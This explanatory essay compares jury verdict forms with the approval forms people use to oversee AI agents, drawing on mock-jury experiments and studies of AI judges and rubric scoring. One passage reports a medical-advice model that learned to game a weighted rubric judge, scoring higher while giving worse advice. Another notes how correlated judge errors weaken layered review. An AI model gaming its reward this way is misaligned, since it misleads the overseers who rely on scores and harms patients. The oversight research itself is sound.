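# How the structure of required verdicts shapes decisions in human and AI oversight

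## Kinds of verdict form and approval form

A verdict form is the document on which a jury records its decision. An approval form is whatever a reviewer must fill in or click to let an AI system's output or action go ahead. Both determine whether the decider gives one overall result, a score, or findings on separate points, and whether the answer includes written reasons. Jury experiments suggest that the choice of form can change the verdict.

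Lawyers have argued about verdict forms for centuries, but approval forms for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email) are only a few years old. Few studies test these approval forms directly, so most of the evidence comes from jury research and experiments on AI judges. An AI judge is a language model that assesses an output, often one written by another model.

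### Verdict forms

An invented case shows how the legal forms differ. Rosa Ortiz runs a bakery in California and used to keep the accounts of a local charity. Paul Hale tells two of her customers that she "knows where the charity's money went", and she sues him for defamation. *CACI No. 1704. Defamation per se* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), the state's model jury instruction for cases about a private person and a private matter, requires Ortiz to prove that Hale made the statement to someone other than her, that the listeners reasonably understood it to be about her, and that he failed to use reasonable care to find out whether it was true. Because Hale only hinted at theft, she must also prove that the listeners reasonably understood the hint. Hale can win by proving that the statement was substantially true.

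Suppose the jury sides with Ortiz on every point except one. It finds that Hale made the statement, that the customers understood it, and that it was false. But a trustee had shown Hale a letter accusing Ortiz, and Hale had telephoned the charity before he spoke. The jurors think this was reasonable care, so Ortiz loses.

A **general verdict** states only the overall result. Here the jury would write, "We find for the defendant". That line doesn't show whether the jurors thought Hale was careful, thought Ortiz was a thief, or doubted that Hale had said anything. Lipscomb (1940), in *Special Verdicts Under the Federal Rules*, points out that the jury has by then understood the law as the judge explained it, found the facts in conflicting testimony, and applied the law to those facts. Lipscomb quotes the legal scholar Edson Sunderland, who called the outcome a compound "incapable of being broken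 up into its constituent parts".

A general verdict form also gives jurors no method for reaching a verdict. *Reaching a Verdict* (Sood, 2023) describes the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of a blood-testing company, who faced eleven counts. The jurors had nearly forty pages of instructions and a form that asked only for their conclusions. One juror drew up a worksheet by hand that listed what a conviction required on each count, and the jurors had a court official photocopy it.

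A **special verdict** is a set of findings on separate factual questions, from which the judge, not the jury, derives the result. The Judicial Council of California has a model form for cases like Ortiz's, and a 2017 draft of it contains ten questions. The first five decide whether Hale is liable. Shortened and filled in, they read:

1. Did Hale make the statement to someone other than Ortiz? *Yes.*
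2. Did the listeners reasonably understand that he meant her? *Yes.*
3. Did they reasonably take him to mean that she had committed a crime? *Yes.*
4. Was the statement substantially true? *No.*
5. Did Hale fail to take reasonable care over its truth? *No.*

After the second "no", the form directs the jury to stop and sign, leaving the remaining questions, which deal with money, blank. The judge applies the law to the five answers and enters judgment for Hale. Ortiz has lost, as she would have under a general verdict, but she can now show her customers that a jury found the accusation false. The wording needs attention because "no" to question 4 helps Ortiz, while "no" to question 5 defeats her claim. A written series of factual questions that leads a jury to its verdict in logical order is called a **question trail** or route to verdict.

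A verdict form with separate questions can record finer distinctions than a single result would. In the civil suit that the writer E. Jean Carroll brought against Donald Trump, the jury answered "no" to the question of whether Carroll had proved rape and "yes" to the next question, on sexual abuse, according to CBS News' *Read the full Trump-E. Jean Carroll verdict text here*.

In a **general verdict with written questions**, the jury answers factual questions, called interrogatories, and also gives the overall result. Ortiz's jury might get only questions 4 and 5, followed by a line for naming the winner. Lipscomb distinguishes the two forms by purpose, since a special verdict replaces the general verdict, while the added questions only test it.

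In US federal courts, Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure provides for both special verdicts and the hybrid form. Part (a) lets the judge require a special verdict, with a written finding on each factual issue. Under the original text, which Lipscomb reprints, if the form omits an issue and no party demands it before the jury retires, the parties lose their right to a jury on that issue and the judge may decide it. Part (b) covers the hybrid, in which the answers and the verdict can conflict. For example, the jurors might answer that Hale took reasonable care and then, perhaps out of sympathy, find for Ortiz. Gusdorff (2021), in *An appellate perspective on verdict forms*, sets out the judge's options. If the answers agree with each other but not with the verdict, the judge may enter judgment according to the answers, send the jury back to reconsider, or order a new trial. If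 the answers also contradict each other, the judge may not enter judgment and must choose one of the other two options. Under California's simpler rule, the specific findings prevail over the general verdict.

Authors use different names for these forms. Sood calls the hybrid a "special verdict" and the form in which the judge derives the result a "true special verdict". Her earlier article, *What's So Special About General Verdicts?*, lists several more labels for the hybrid, including "special findings" and "verdict with interrogatories". The legal reference service Practical Law notes that even under Rule 49 the line between a special and a general verdict is sometimes unclear. Gusdorff explains that California courts classify a form by its content and ignore its title. From here on, "special verdict" always means the form in which the judge derives the result.

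In the United States, the form depends largely on the kind of trial. Special verdicts and written questions are common in civil trials, where the judge usually decides which form to use. Criminal trials use general verdicts by default, and criminal courts have long disfavoured the alternatives, chiefly for fear of constraining a jury that might want to acquit. Sood describes some exceptions under complicated statutes such as the federal racketeering law, where courts have been more willing to accept written questions. The pure special verdict faces a further obstacle in criminal cases because the Constitution requires the jury itself to find the defendant guilty.

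A **reasoned verdict** is one that the jury must support with stated reasons. Spain requires it of its criminal juries. Ortiz's suit would never reach a Spanish jury, but on a form of this kind the jurors would have to add something like: "We find that Hale took reasonable care, because he had seen the trustee's letter and telephoned the charity." Spain's jury law of 1995 asks for a succinct explanation of why the jury accepted or rejected particular facts as proved, and courts enforce this duty. The Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), Spain's official gazette, reports a case in which the jurors had their first voting record returned because it lacked reasons, with an explanation of what to correct. In another case, from Valencia, the regional high court annulled a judgment that rested on a jury's verdict. The claimant then argued before the Tribunal Constitucional, Spain's constitutional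 court, that the voting record did contain the succinct explanation the law demands. Thaman (2011) describes a lively body of Spanish high-court decisions on how good and how full such reasons must be. Burd and Hans (2018), in *Reasoned Verdicts*, object that untrained jurors must produce reasons that conform precisely to the law, and often need the court's help to write them.

### Approval forms

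No equivalent of Rule 49 governs the forms that people use to oversee AI, so whoever builds the software chooses the form. A second invented example can illustrate all of these forms. A company's AI agent maintains its customer database. When an employee asks it to tidy up, the agent finds 1,140 pairs of duplicate records and requests permission to merge each pair and delete the spare. The request goes to Dana Lee, a colleague who reviews such requests. The merge is what the employee wanted, and it affects only duplicates. However, nobody has backed up the database for a month, so a mistake would be permanent.

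With **binary approval**, Lee can only approve or reject. Like a general verdict, her answer doesn't show what she noticed or missed. If she approves, nobody can tell from her approval whether she knew about the missing backup and accepted the risk or never thought to look.

With a **graded score**, she rates the request on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. Suppose she gives it 3 out of 5 for safety. The merge runs if the company's cut-off is 3 and stops if it is 4. Lee's judgment is the same in both cases, so whoever chose the cut-off has in effect made part of the decision.

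**Itemised criteria**, also called a rubric, are a list of separate requirements, each of which she judges on its own. Lee's list might look like this:

- The change does what the requester asked for. *Yes.*
- It affects only duplicate records. *Yes.*
- A backup from the past day exists. *No.*
- It keeps each customer's contact preferences. *Yes.*

These answers need a **combining rule** to turn them into one decision. The merge stops if the rule is "all must pass", but goes ahead without a backup if the rule is "three out of four".

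Who applies the combining rule also matters. If the software applies it, Lee is like a jury that returns a special verdict, because she supplies the findings and the software derives the result. If she fills in the list and then clicks approve or reject herself, she is using the hybrid, and she may tick "no backup" and approve anyway. Rule 49(b) provides for conflicts of that kind, but an approval form does so only if its designer anticipated them. Adding a compulsory comment box to any of these forms brings it closer to a reasoned verdict.

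| Approval form | Closest legal form | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Binary approval | General verdict | A jury decides one case after a trial; a reviewer may decide hundreds of requests a day. |
| Graded score | None among the verdicts; a damages award is also a number | The award is itself the outcome, while a score needs a cut-off. |
| Itemised criteria, software derives the result | Special verdict | A judge applies public law and hears objections; the software applies a rule that the company wrote. |
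| Itemised criteria, reviewer also decides | General verdict with written questions | Court rules say what happens in a clash; an approval form may have no such rule. |
| Any form with compulsory comments | Reasoned verdict | A Spanish court can reject inadequate reasons; a comment box may accept any text. |

The difference in the first row affects all the others. Jurors hear both sides, get the law from a judge and discuss the case before they answer. Lee works alone, and what she knows about the merge may come largely from the agent that requested permission to carry it out. A result from jury research is therefore a reason to test for the same effect in reviewers, but it can't replace that test.

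### Two standards: accuracy and accountability

Accuracy needs splitting in two, because a reviewer can be wrong in two ways that cost different things. A **false approval** lets through something that the reviewer should have stopped. A **false rejection** stops something that the reviewer should have let through. If Lee approves the merge without a backup, that is a false approval, and the company may lose customer records for good. If she turns down a harmless correction to a postcode, that is a false rejection, which costs some time and perhaps some of her colleagues' patience. Each kind of error has its own rate:

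- false approval rate = false approvals ÷ all requests that the reviewer should have stopped
- false rejection rate = false rejections ÷ all requests that the reviewer should have let through

A single accuracy figure can hide the error that matters more. If 10 of a day's 200 requests are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time but has a false approval rate of 100%. A second reviewer who stops 8 of the 10 harmful requests but also rejects 19 of the 190 harmless ones is right only 89.5% of the time, with a false approval rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%. Most companies would choose the second reviewer to guard a customer database. Courts also make two kinds of error, and their usual names, wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, are clearer than terms based on approval.

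**Accountability** means that someone can later see who decided what, and why. It is separate from accuracy, since Lee might reject the merge for a good reason without recording it, or approve it by mistake and record her reasons in full.

The form also affects who has to answer for a decision. In medieval England, a jury that gave a false verdict, even through an honest misunderstanding of the law, risked a proceeding called attaint, whose penalties included prison and the loss of the jurors' goods. A statute of 1285 allowed jurors to state the facts and leave the legal conclusion to the judges, who were reluctant to take it on. Sood quotes the legal scholar Edmund Morgan, who wrote that the two sides were fighting over "the evasion of responsibility".

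Approval forms can spread responsibility in a similar way. If Lee clicks approve, a log may record her name, the time and the request, but not her reasons. If she fills in the list and the software allows the merge because three of the four items passed, the log will show that she reported the missing backup. An investigator would also need to know who wrote the three-out-of-four rule to learn why the merge still ran.

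## One overall verdict or several findings: the jury experiments

In 2021 Sood could find only two published empirical studies of verdict forms: a 1990 experiment on a civil case and a 1994 survey of real trials. There are now two newer sets of experiments, one civil and one criminal. The form made no difference to who won in the 1990 experiment, but in the newer ones it often did, usually hurting the side that had to prove its case. All the experiments used mock jurors, volunteers who decide an invented case, and none tested people who review the work of AI systems.

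### The two early studies

In a 1990 experiment described in *Special Verdicts as Guides to Jury Decision Making*, Elizabeth Wiggins and Steven Breckler showed mock jurors a video of a trial in which the plaintiff made two defamation claims. Some jurors gave a general verdict on liability, while others answered a set of factual questions on a special verdict form. Burd, Hans, Phalen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Diverging Decisions?* that the two groups made similar decisions on liability, but those using the special form awarded more in compensatory damages, which cover a plaintiff's losses.

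The higher awards may stem from how juries arrive at a figure. Greene and Bornstein (2000), in *Precious Little Guidance*, report that jurors find damages harder to decide than liability, and suggest that vague instructions lead jurors to mix the two discussions. A juror with lingering doubts about liability might then reduce the award. Answering separate questions could settle those doubts point by point and leave the juror with less reason to do so. This is only a guess, and the result itself is fragile, since Burd and colleagues later looked for the same difference in damages in a similar case and didn't find it.

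Wiggins and Breckler also tested whether the special verdict form helped jurors understand the law. Nepveu's *Beyond “Guilty” or “Not Guilty”* (2003) reports that jurors who used the form better understood the burden of proof, the rule about which side must prove a point, but were no better than other jurors at applying it to sets of facts.

The researchers had two explanations for the similar verdicts. One was that jurors could easily see which answers would help which side. Their overall impressions of the parties correlated closely with the results, so a juror who favoured the plaintiff may have given the answers that let her win. The other was that two biases had cancelled each other out. A long list of questions could have hurt the plaintiff, who had to succeed on each one, while the emphasis on two separate claims could have hurt the defendant. If the second explanation is right, the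 form did affect the jurors, and a trial with only one claim should show the effect.

*Trial Complexity*, a 1994 study by Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod, surveyed judges and jurors in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in real courts. Jurors who had used special verdict forms felt better informed than other jurors. Nepveu reports that they were also more satisfied that their verdict was correct and more confident that it reflected a proper understanding of the judge's instructions. They rated the forms the most helpful aid for handling large amounts of information.

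Heuer and Penrod randomly chose which jurors could take notes and question witnesses, but they did not assign verdict forms and only recorded which one each court used. Judges who choose special forms may also differ from other judges, for example by giving clearer instructions, and any such difference could explain the jurors' satisfaction. Criminal courts almost never use the pure special verdict, so at least some of these "special" forms were probably hybrids, on which the jury still gave the overall result. Above all, the jurors reported how they felt about their verdicts, and nobody could check whether those verdicts were right.

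### One claim on four forms

Burd and colleagues reduced the story that Wiggins and Breckler had used to a single claim. A man implies that his maid of two years stole an expensive piece of jewellery, which later turns up in his house. She applies for other jobs without success, and learns that he has told the manager of a country club about the supposed theft and her "suspicious" behaviour. She sues him for defamation.

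In their first experiment, 267 people read a short summary of this case and the judge's instructions online, then decided it alone. Chance determined which of four forms each person received:

- a general verdict;
- a special verdict;
- a general verdict with reasons before it;
- a general verdict with reasons after it.

The special verdict form had four questions. The first three asked whether the maid had proved that her employer made a defamatory statement about her, that it injured her, and that he made it with malice or reckless disregard for her interests. The fourth asked whether the employer had proved that the statement was true. Each side had to prove its points "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning that they were more likely true than not. The maid won only if the answers to the first three questions were yes and the answer to the fourth was no. Jurors in the two groups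 that gave reasons wrote about the legal and factual support for a finding in favour of each side.

Based on the 1990 results, the researchers predicted similar verdicts on liability and higher damages on the special form. Instead, the verdicts differed between the forms, while damages didn't differ detectably. Only 27 of the 71 jurors with the special form (38%) gave the answers needed to make the employer liable. On the other three forms, 149 of 196 jurors (76%) found for the maid, calculated by subtracting those 27 from the total of 176 across all four forms.

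Burd and colleagues express the difference as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a result in two groups. The odds are the chance that the result happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of a finding for the maid were 12.94 times as high on the plain general verdict as on the special form, 11.94 times as high with reasons after the verdict, and 4.78 times as high with reasons before it. These ratios compare odds, not probabilities, and come from a statistical model that adjusts for each juror's mood and impressions of the two sides, so they don't mean that a general verdict made her thirteen times as likely to win. In the unadjusted counts, her odds on the three general forms together were about five times her odds on the special form.

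The reasons seem to have mattered much less than the questions. The researchers varied when jurors gave reasons because an earlier experiment with judges in China found that writing reasons first reduced the influence of emotion. Here they judged the verdicts on the three general forms to be comparable. The lower odds ratio for reasons given first may reflect a difference, but with only about 65 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. The case also stirred little emotion in the jurors, so there was little for the reasons to reduce.

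Jurors with the special form rated the maid, her employer and their cases much as the other jurors did, and were equally confident in their decisions. The form therefore changed the result without visibly changing what jurors thought of the evidence.

Sixteen of the 71 jurors answered "no" to all four questions, rejecting every part of the maid's claim and also the employer's defence that the statement was true. Eight others agreed that the statement was defamatory, harmful and not proved true, but found no malice or recklessness. Six answered "yes" to all four questions, so they accepted the employer's defence as well as her claim. In total, 15 jurors were one answer short of a finding for her. Even if all 15 would have sided with her on a general form, her share would have risen only to 59%, so they can't explain the whole gap.

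Some jurors may have misread the questions. Four said that the maid hadn't proved a defamatory statement, then said that the defamatory statement had injured her. The word "defamatory" may have contributed to the confusion, since it puts a legal conclusion into what looks like a question of fact. The California form in Ortiz's case avoids this by having jurors decide what Hale said and how his listeners understood it.

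The experiment also varied the maid's race, but only through her name (Latoya Jackson or Jennifer Becker). Race had no detectable effect on the verdicts. However, 44% of the jurors failed a question about her race, so the experiment can't show whether any of the forms reduces racial bias. The researchers had already removed 145 of their 412 recruits, most for failing attention checks. Discussion is also central to real juries, but these jurors didn't discuss the case with anyone.

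### The same claim before deliberating juries

The second experiment added discussion. The participants, students and people recruited through online advertisements, met by video call during the COVID-19 pandemic. They listened to a recorded trial of about 75 minutes, with lawyers' speeches and witnesses for both sides, while looking at photographs of the people involved. The maid was now named either Ana Velasquez or Jennifer Becker. After exclusions, the researchers had 220 jurors on 49 juries.

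Before any discussion, 46% of these jurors favoured the employer, 32% favoured the maid and 22% were unsure. In the first experiment, the maid had more initial support than the employer, so the longer trial, the different jurors or the option of answering "unsure" had changed jurors' initial views.

Twenty-two juries then used a general verdict. The other 27 answered the same four questions as before, and for each answer they listed the evidence they had relied on and gave a short explanation. This resembles the Spanish reasoned verdict, except that the answers alone determined the result. Burd and colleagues report that 92.6% of the juries on the special form found the employer not liable, against 40.9% on the general form. The counts behind these percentages are small:

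| Form and plaintiff | Liable | Hung | Not liable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General, Becker | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| General, Velasquez | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Special with reasons, Becker | 0 | Not possible | 15 |
| Special with reasons, Velasquez | 2 | Not possible | 10 |

The percentages are correct (25 of 27 is 92.6% and 9 of 22 is 40.9%), but the two groups of juries decided under different rules. Juries with the general form had to reach a unanimous verdict within 30 minutes, and eight of the 22 hung. Juries with the special form could settle each question by majority vote, so they couldn't hang. The 40.9% therefore counts eight juries that never reached a verdict as if they had declined to clear the employer. Of the 14 general-form juries that did reach a verdict, nine (64%) found for him, which reduces the gap from 52 percentage points to 28.

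The researchers left the hung juries out of their statistical test, as they had to if they wanted to compare verdicts. The test gave a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the form had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when this figure is below 0.05. Leaving out the hung juries carries its own assumption, though, because more time or a majority rule would have forced them one way or the other. Running the same test on different guesses about those eight juries gives:

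| Outcome of the eight hung juries | General-verdict juries that find "not liable" | p-value against 25 of 27 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All find for the maid | 9 of 22 (41%) | below 0.001 |
| Four find for each side | 13 of 22 (59%) | 0.007 |
| Left out, as in the published test | 9 of 14 (64%) | 0.04 |
| All find for the employer | 17 of 22 (77%) | 0.22 |

The main comparison thus matches the guess that gives the largest effect. Under the opposite guess, the result is no longer significant. The researchers asked each hung jury how its members had divided, and those numbers would narrow the range.

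Even the published test depends on just seven juries that found for the maid, five on the general form and two on the special form. If one of those five had gone the other way, the p-value would have been about 0.16. Burd and colleagues also give a confidence interval (a range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 0.01 to 1.13 for the odds ratio. The interval just includes 1, which would mean no effect, although the p-value falls just below the usual threshold. The two calculations handle small samples slightly differently, and the result is borderline because it depends on which one a reader prefers.

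The voting rule could also have shifted the verdicts on its own. A majority vote tends to magnify the lead of whichever side starts ahead, and 59% of the jurors who had made up their minds before the discussion favoured the employer. If juries of five were drawn at random from people with those views, about two-thirds would have a majority for him. That is well short of 93%, so the voting rule is unlikely to explain the whole result.

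Of the 27 juries with the special form, 17 (63%) answered "no" to the first question, whether the maid had proved a defamatory statement, and that was enough to defeat her claim. Almost exactly the same share of general-verdict juries found for the employer when they reached a verdict. Only two of the ten special-form juries that answered "yes" went on to find him liable, so in this comparison the maid's extra losses came from the later questions.

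Individual jurors also changed sides more often on the special form. The researchers scored a move from "liable" to "not liable" as −1 and the reverse as +1. The average was −0.30 on the special form and −0.08 on the general form, again excluding hung juries. The comparison counts each juror separately, but members of one jury share a verdict, so it provides less evidence than the same number of independent decisions would.

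Confidence hadn't differed in the first experiment, but here it was higher among jurors who used the special form with reasons. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation, usually considered small to medium in psychology. Burd and colleagues suggest that the more demanding task made jurors surer of the outcome. A simpler explanation is that hung juries, all of them in the general-verdict group, lowered that group's score. The score combined several answers, giving the most weight to how far a juror agreed with the group's verdict, and the analysis covered all 220 jurors, including those whose juries hadn't reached one.

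The second experiment changed the questions, the reasons and the voting rule together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Its result is more believable because separate questions also hurt the maid's case in the first experiment, where everyone decided alone and there could be no hung jury. Together, the two experiments give fair evidence that this set of questions favoured the defendant in this case, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a real jury room.

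### Criminal cases

The best-known statement of the fear that written questions would harm criminal defendants comes from *United States v. Spock*, a 1969 appeal about resistance to the military draft. The trial judge had put ten questions to the jury, which convicted four of the five defendants. The appeal court overturned the convictions. It reasoned that a series of questions, each seeming to call for an answer against the defendant, could lead reluctant jurors to a conviction they would have resisted if asked about the case as a whole. The court ruled this way even though, as Nepveu notes, the judge had told the jurors to answer the questions only after reaching their general verdict.

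In *Verdict Format on Trial* (Vanderbilt Law Review, 2026), Sood tests experimentally whether this fear is justified. Some of her mock jurors gave a general verdict of guilty or not guilty, while others answered a sequence of questions before giving their verdict. Her "special verdict" is the hybrid form, since jurors still give the final verdict, and it is close to the form that the *Spock* court rejected.

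In the first experiment, as Burd and colleagues summarise it, jurors who answered the questions acquitted more often than those who didn't. This is the reverse of what the *Spock* court feared, at least for the case tested. But the jurors who answered the questions didn't understand the law any better than the others, which weakens the most obvious argument for written questions, that they improve verdicts by teaching jurors the law. The questions may have worked in another way, for example by making jurors notice that the prosecution had to prove every element of the crime.

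The second experiment involved a mercy killing, where sympathy might lead jurors to acquit. Jurors who gave only a general verdict were more likely than those who answered separate questions to convict the defendant of a lesser crime, but only when he was Christian, whether Black or White. The difference disappeared when he was Muslim. Burd and colleagues take the two experiments to mean that separate questions may lead to more leniency, but only for some defendants.

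If that reading is right, the questions gave Christian defendants an advantage that the Muslim defendant didn't share. The form seems to have created a gap between defendants, even though supporters of special verdicts often argue that answering one point at a time leaves less room for general impressions and prejudice. A single case can't establish that as a rule, but it does show why it isn't enough to measure the average effect, since a form could be harmless or even generous to defendants on average and still treat some groups worse than others.

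Lawyers' expectations fit parts of these results. Sood surveyed more than 1,600 people, including judges, lawyers and members of the public, about general verdicts and the hybrid form. Prosecutors were the group most opposed to written questions in criminal trials, which makes sense if such questions lead to more acquittals. On civil cases, 65% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 59% of defence lawyers said the effect of a special verdict depended on the case. Those who took a side generally thought it favoured the defence. These are opinions, and the lawyers may have been repeating what other lawyers had told them.

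### Why the results conflict

The three civil experiments use the same story about a maid and a missing piece of jewellery. The facts of the dispute therefore can't easily explain why the 1990 result differs from the later two, but the number of claims might. Wiggins and Breckler suspected that their second claim had hidden a bias against the plaintiff, and when Burd and colleagues removed that claim, such a bias appeared. This fits the suspicion well but doesn't prove it, because the experiments also differed in their participants and in how they presented the trial, and nobody has run the one-claim and two-claim versions side by side.

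Burd and colleagues favour another explanation, that their jurors didn't realise how their answers would affect the verdict. Jurors who want the maid to win can't steer the result if they don't know that "no" on malice defeats her claim. The jurors could have inferred some of this from the forms, though, which had instructions to award damages only after one particular combination of answers and, in the second experiment, to skip the remaining questions after a "no" to the first. To test this directly, the researchers propose asking jurors in future studies which verdict they think they have given. The explanation can't account for Sood's acquittals, because her jurors chose the final verdict themselves.

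The burden of proof offers a more general explanation. Burd and colleagues' special form worked against the plaintiff, and the questions in Sood's first experiment worked against the prosecution. The plaintiff and the prosecution each had to prove several things, and a form that lists them gives jurors a separate occasion to doubt each one. The legal scholar David Lombardero has argued that separate questions have the opposite effect in civil cases, because they stop a jury from rejecting a complicated claim wholesale. The 16 jurors in Sood's first experiment who answered "no" to everything are a small piece of evidence against this, since they rejected the whole case despite the separate questions.

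A related possibility is that separate questions interrupt the way jurors weigh evidence. Jurors tend to fit it into a single story, and a general verdict lets them choose the result that suits the story best. Interrupting this would explain how jurors in the first experiment could think as highly of the maid's case as the other jurors did and still find against her. The same tendency would explain the 1990 result if the jurors in that study saw where each answer led and adjusted their answers to suit the story.

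If the burden-of-proof explanation holds outside the courtroom, Dana Lee, the reviewer in the database example, should reject more requests when every item on a list must pass than when she makes a single choice between approve and reject. She would make fewer false approvals but more false rejections. These experiments didn't test that prediction.

The change in verdicts doesn't show which form is more accurate, because the case had no agreed right answer. In the first experiment, 38% of jurors found for the maid with the special form, compared with 76% with the other forms. If she deserved to win, the special form raised the share of wrong verdicts from 24% to 62%. If her employer deserved to win, it cut that share from 76% to 38%. Burd and colleagues suggest that special verdicts may be unfair to plaintiffs, since the case was ambiguous and they would have expected each side to win about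 half the time. This benchmark has two problems. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the plaintiff hasn't proved her claim, so by law she should lose. And in the first experiment, the special form came closer to an even split than the other forms did.

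## How separate answers are combined into one decision

On the special verdict form in the defamation experiments, the maid won only if jurors answered all four questions in her favor. The law set this rule, and the jurors couldn't change it. Under a less strict rule, she would have won with some of the same answers.

### Three combining rules

Dana Lee's list for the database merge covered the requester's wishes, duplicates, backups and contact preferences. Suppose the company adds a fifth requirement, that the merge must keep each customer's order history.

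Under the rule **all must pass**, a single "no" stops the merge, however good the other answers are.

A **weighted sum** gives each requirement a weight and produces a score:

score = weights of the criteria met ÷ total positive weight

The merge runs if the score reaches a cut-off. If the backup has a weight of 3 and the other four requirements have a weight of 1 each, the total is 7. A merge without a backup scores 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57, while one that loses only the order histories scores 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86. With a cut-off of 0.8, a missing backup always stops the merge, but no other single failure does. The "four of five" rule is a weighted sum with equal weights and the same cut-off.

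The formula divides by the *positive* weight because a list can also include penalties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this version with AI judges. Suppose the company adds a penalty of −2 for changing records in another database. A merge that meets all five requirements but also changes those records scores (7 − 2) ÷ 7 = 0.71, so it stops.

With an **overall judgment informed by the answers**, Lee goes through the list and then approves or rejects the merge as she sees fit, without doing any arithmetic. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI version, in which the judge read the whole list, including labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

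### What each rule does to errors

The same small mistakes lead to very different decisions depending on the rule. Suppose Lee correctly passes a merge on 95% of the requirements it meets and wrongly passes it on 10% of those it fails. Suppose also that her errors are independent, so a mistake on one requirement doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another.

Under "all must pass", Lee approves a sound merge only if she recognises all five good points. She recognises each one 95% of the time, so she approves 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, of sound merges and turns away more than a fifth. With ten requirements she would approve 59.9% of sound merges, and with twenty only 35.8%. A merge with one flaw gets through if she misses the flaw and passes the other four points, which has a chance of 0.10 × 0.95⁴, or 8.1%.

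Under "four of five", a sound merge can survive one mistake, so Lee's answers approve 97.7% of them (0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05). A merge with one flaw can now get through in three ways:

- Lee spots the flaw and passes the rest: 0.90 × 0.95⁴ = 73.3%.
- She misses the flaw and passes the rest: 0.10 × 0.95⁴ = 8.1%.
- She misses the flaw and wrongly fails one other point: 0.10 × 4 × 0.95³ × 0.05 = 1.7%.

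Before rounding, these add up to 83.2%. In most of these cases, Lee has found the flaw but the rule lets the merge through anyway. More careful reviewing would make this worse, because under this rule a reviewer who never made a mistake would let through every merge with only one flaw.

The weighted rule with the triple-weight backup falls between the two:

| Rule | Approves a sound merge | Approves a merge whose only flaw is a missing backup | Approves a merge with one other flaw |
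|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All must pass | 77.4% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Four of five | 97.7% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Backup counts triple, cut-off 0.8 | 93.7% | 9.9% | 82.7% |

If only the missing backup can do lasting harm, the weighted rule looks best. It stops nearly as many dangerous merges as "all must pass" and rejects far fewer sound ones. If every flaw is serious, the weighted rule is almost as bad as "four of five". The choice therefore depends on how much harm each failure would do, which the list doesn't show. No similar calculation is possible for an overall judgment, because it depends on how Lee weighs the answers in her head.

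### Errors that go together

Real errors are rarely independent. A tired reviewer may pass every item on a list, and a suspicious one may fail every item. In an extreme case, Lee passes every item on 10% of requests, fails every item on 5%, and makes no mistakes on the rest. Her error rates on each requirement are the same as before, but under "all must pass" she now approves 95% of sound merges instead of 77.4%. She also approves 10% of merges with one flaw, a little more than before.

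Linked errors do the most harm when a merge has two flaws. If her errors were independent, she would have to miss each flaw separately, and only 0.9% of such merges would get through. With linked errors, 10% get through, because whenever she misses one flaw she misses the other too. A long list therefore gives much less protection than its length suggests when errors are linked.

AI judges show links of this kind. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays. When a model gave all its sub-scores at once, a single impression of the essay influenced them all, which psychologists call the halo effect. Asking about each quality separately halved the effect. The study found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in the models than in trained human graders, so Lee may well have the same problem.

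Adding a second judge may not help much if it makes the same errors as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined the errors that one AI judge, Jev, made most confidently. Other AI judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The judges were marking texts such as essays and chatbot replies, so the result may not apply to people who approve an agent's actions.

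### When good points make up for bad ones

Under a weighted sum, the points a merge gains on some criteria can offset the points it loses on others. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3, so four optional criteria outweigh an essential one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes what this did to a small language model that gave medical advice. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. An AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the score was a weighted sum of the results. The model's score on lists of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors and kept out of the training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000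 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

The likely reason is that each criterion was worth a fixed number of points, however hard it was to meet. A reminder to drink enough could earn as much as the right decision about whether the patient needed urgent care. The researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

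They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the answers were combined. Grouping the criteria and giving credit for a group only if every criterion in it was met recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. *Rubrics as Rewards* also got its best results from an overall rating, and found that fixed weights gave more control but could be brittle.

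An AI model, not a doctor, scored both measures. In a similar test on writing tasks, the judges preferred the trained model. Training also rewards a model thousands of times for finding easy points, and a single merge request involves no such pressure. But an agent that learned from which of its requests Lee approved could face that pressure.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that the combining rule mattered much less. With the criteria and the judge's answers held constant, neither changing the weights nor nesting the list consistently improved results. The two results are compatible because modest changes to the weights often leave the decision the same, while it matters a great deal whether other points can outweigh a serious failure.

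Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, either. Suppose Lee rates each requirement from 0 to 1, and her ratings range from 0.1 to 0.9 for backups but only from 0.45 to 0.55 for contact preferences. Backups can then change the total by eight times as much as contact preferences can. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) studies this problem in AI judges. Converting each rating to a pass or fail before combining them would remove the imbalance, but it would also leave many answers with the same score.

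### The four answers in the defamation case

*Diverging Decisions?* gives the separate answers of the 71 jurors who used the special verdict form in its first experiment:

| Finding the maid needed | Jurors who made it |
|---|---:|
| Her employer made a defamatory statement about her | 48 (67.6%) |
| The statement injured her | 48 (67.6%) |
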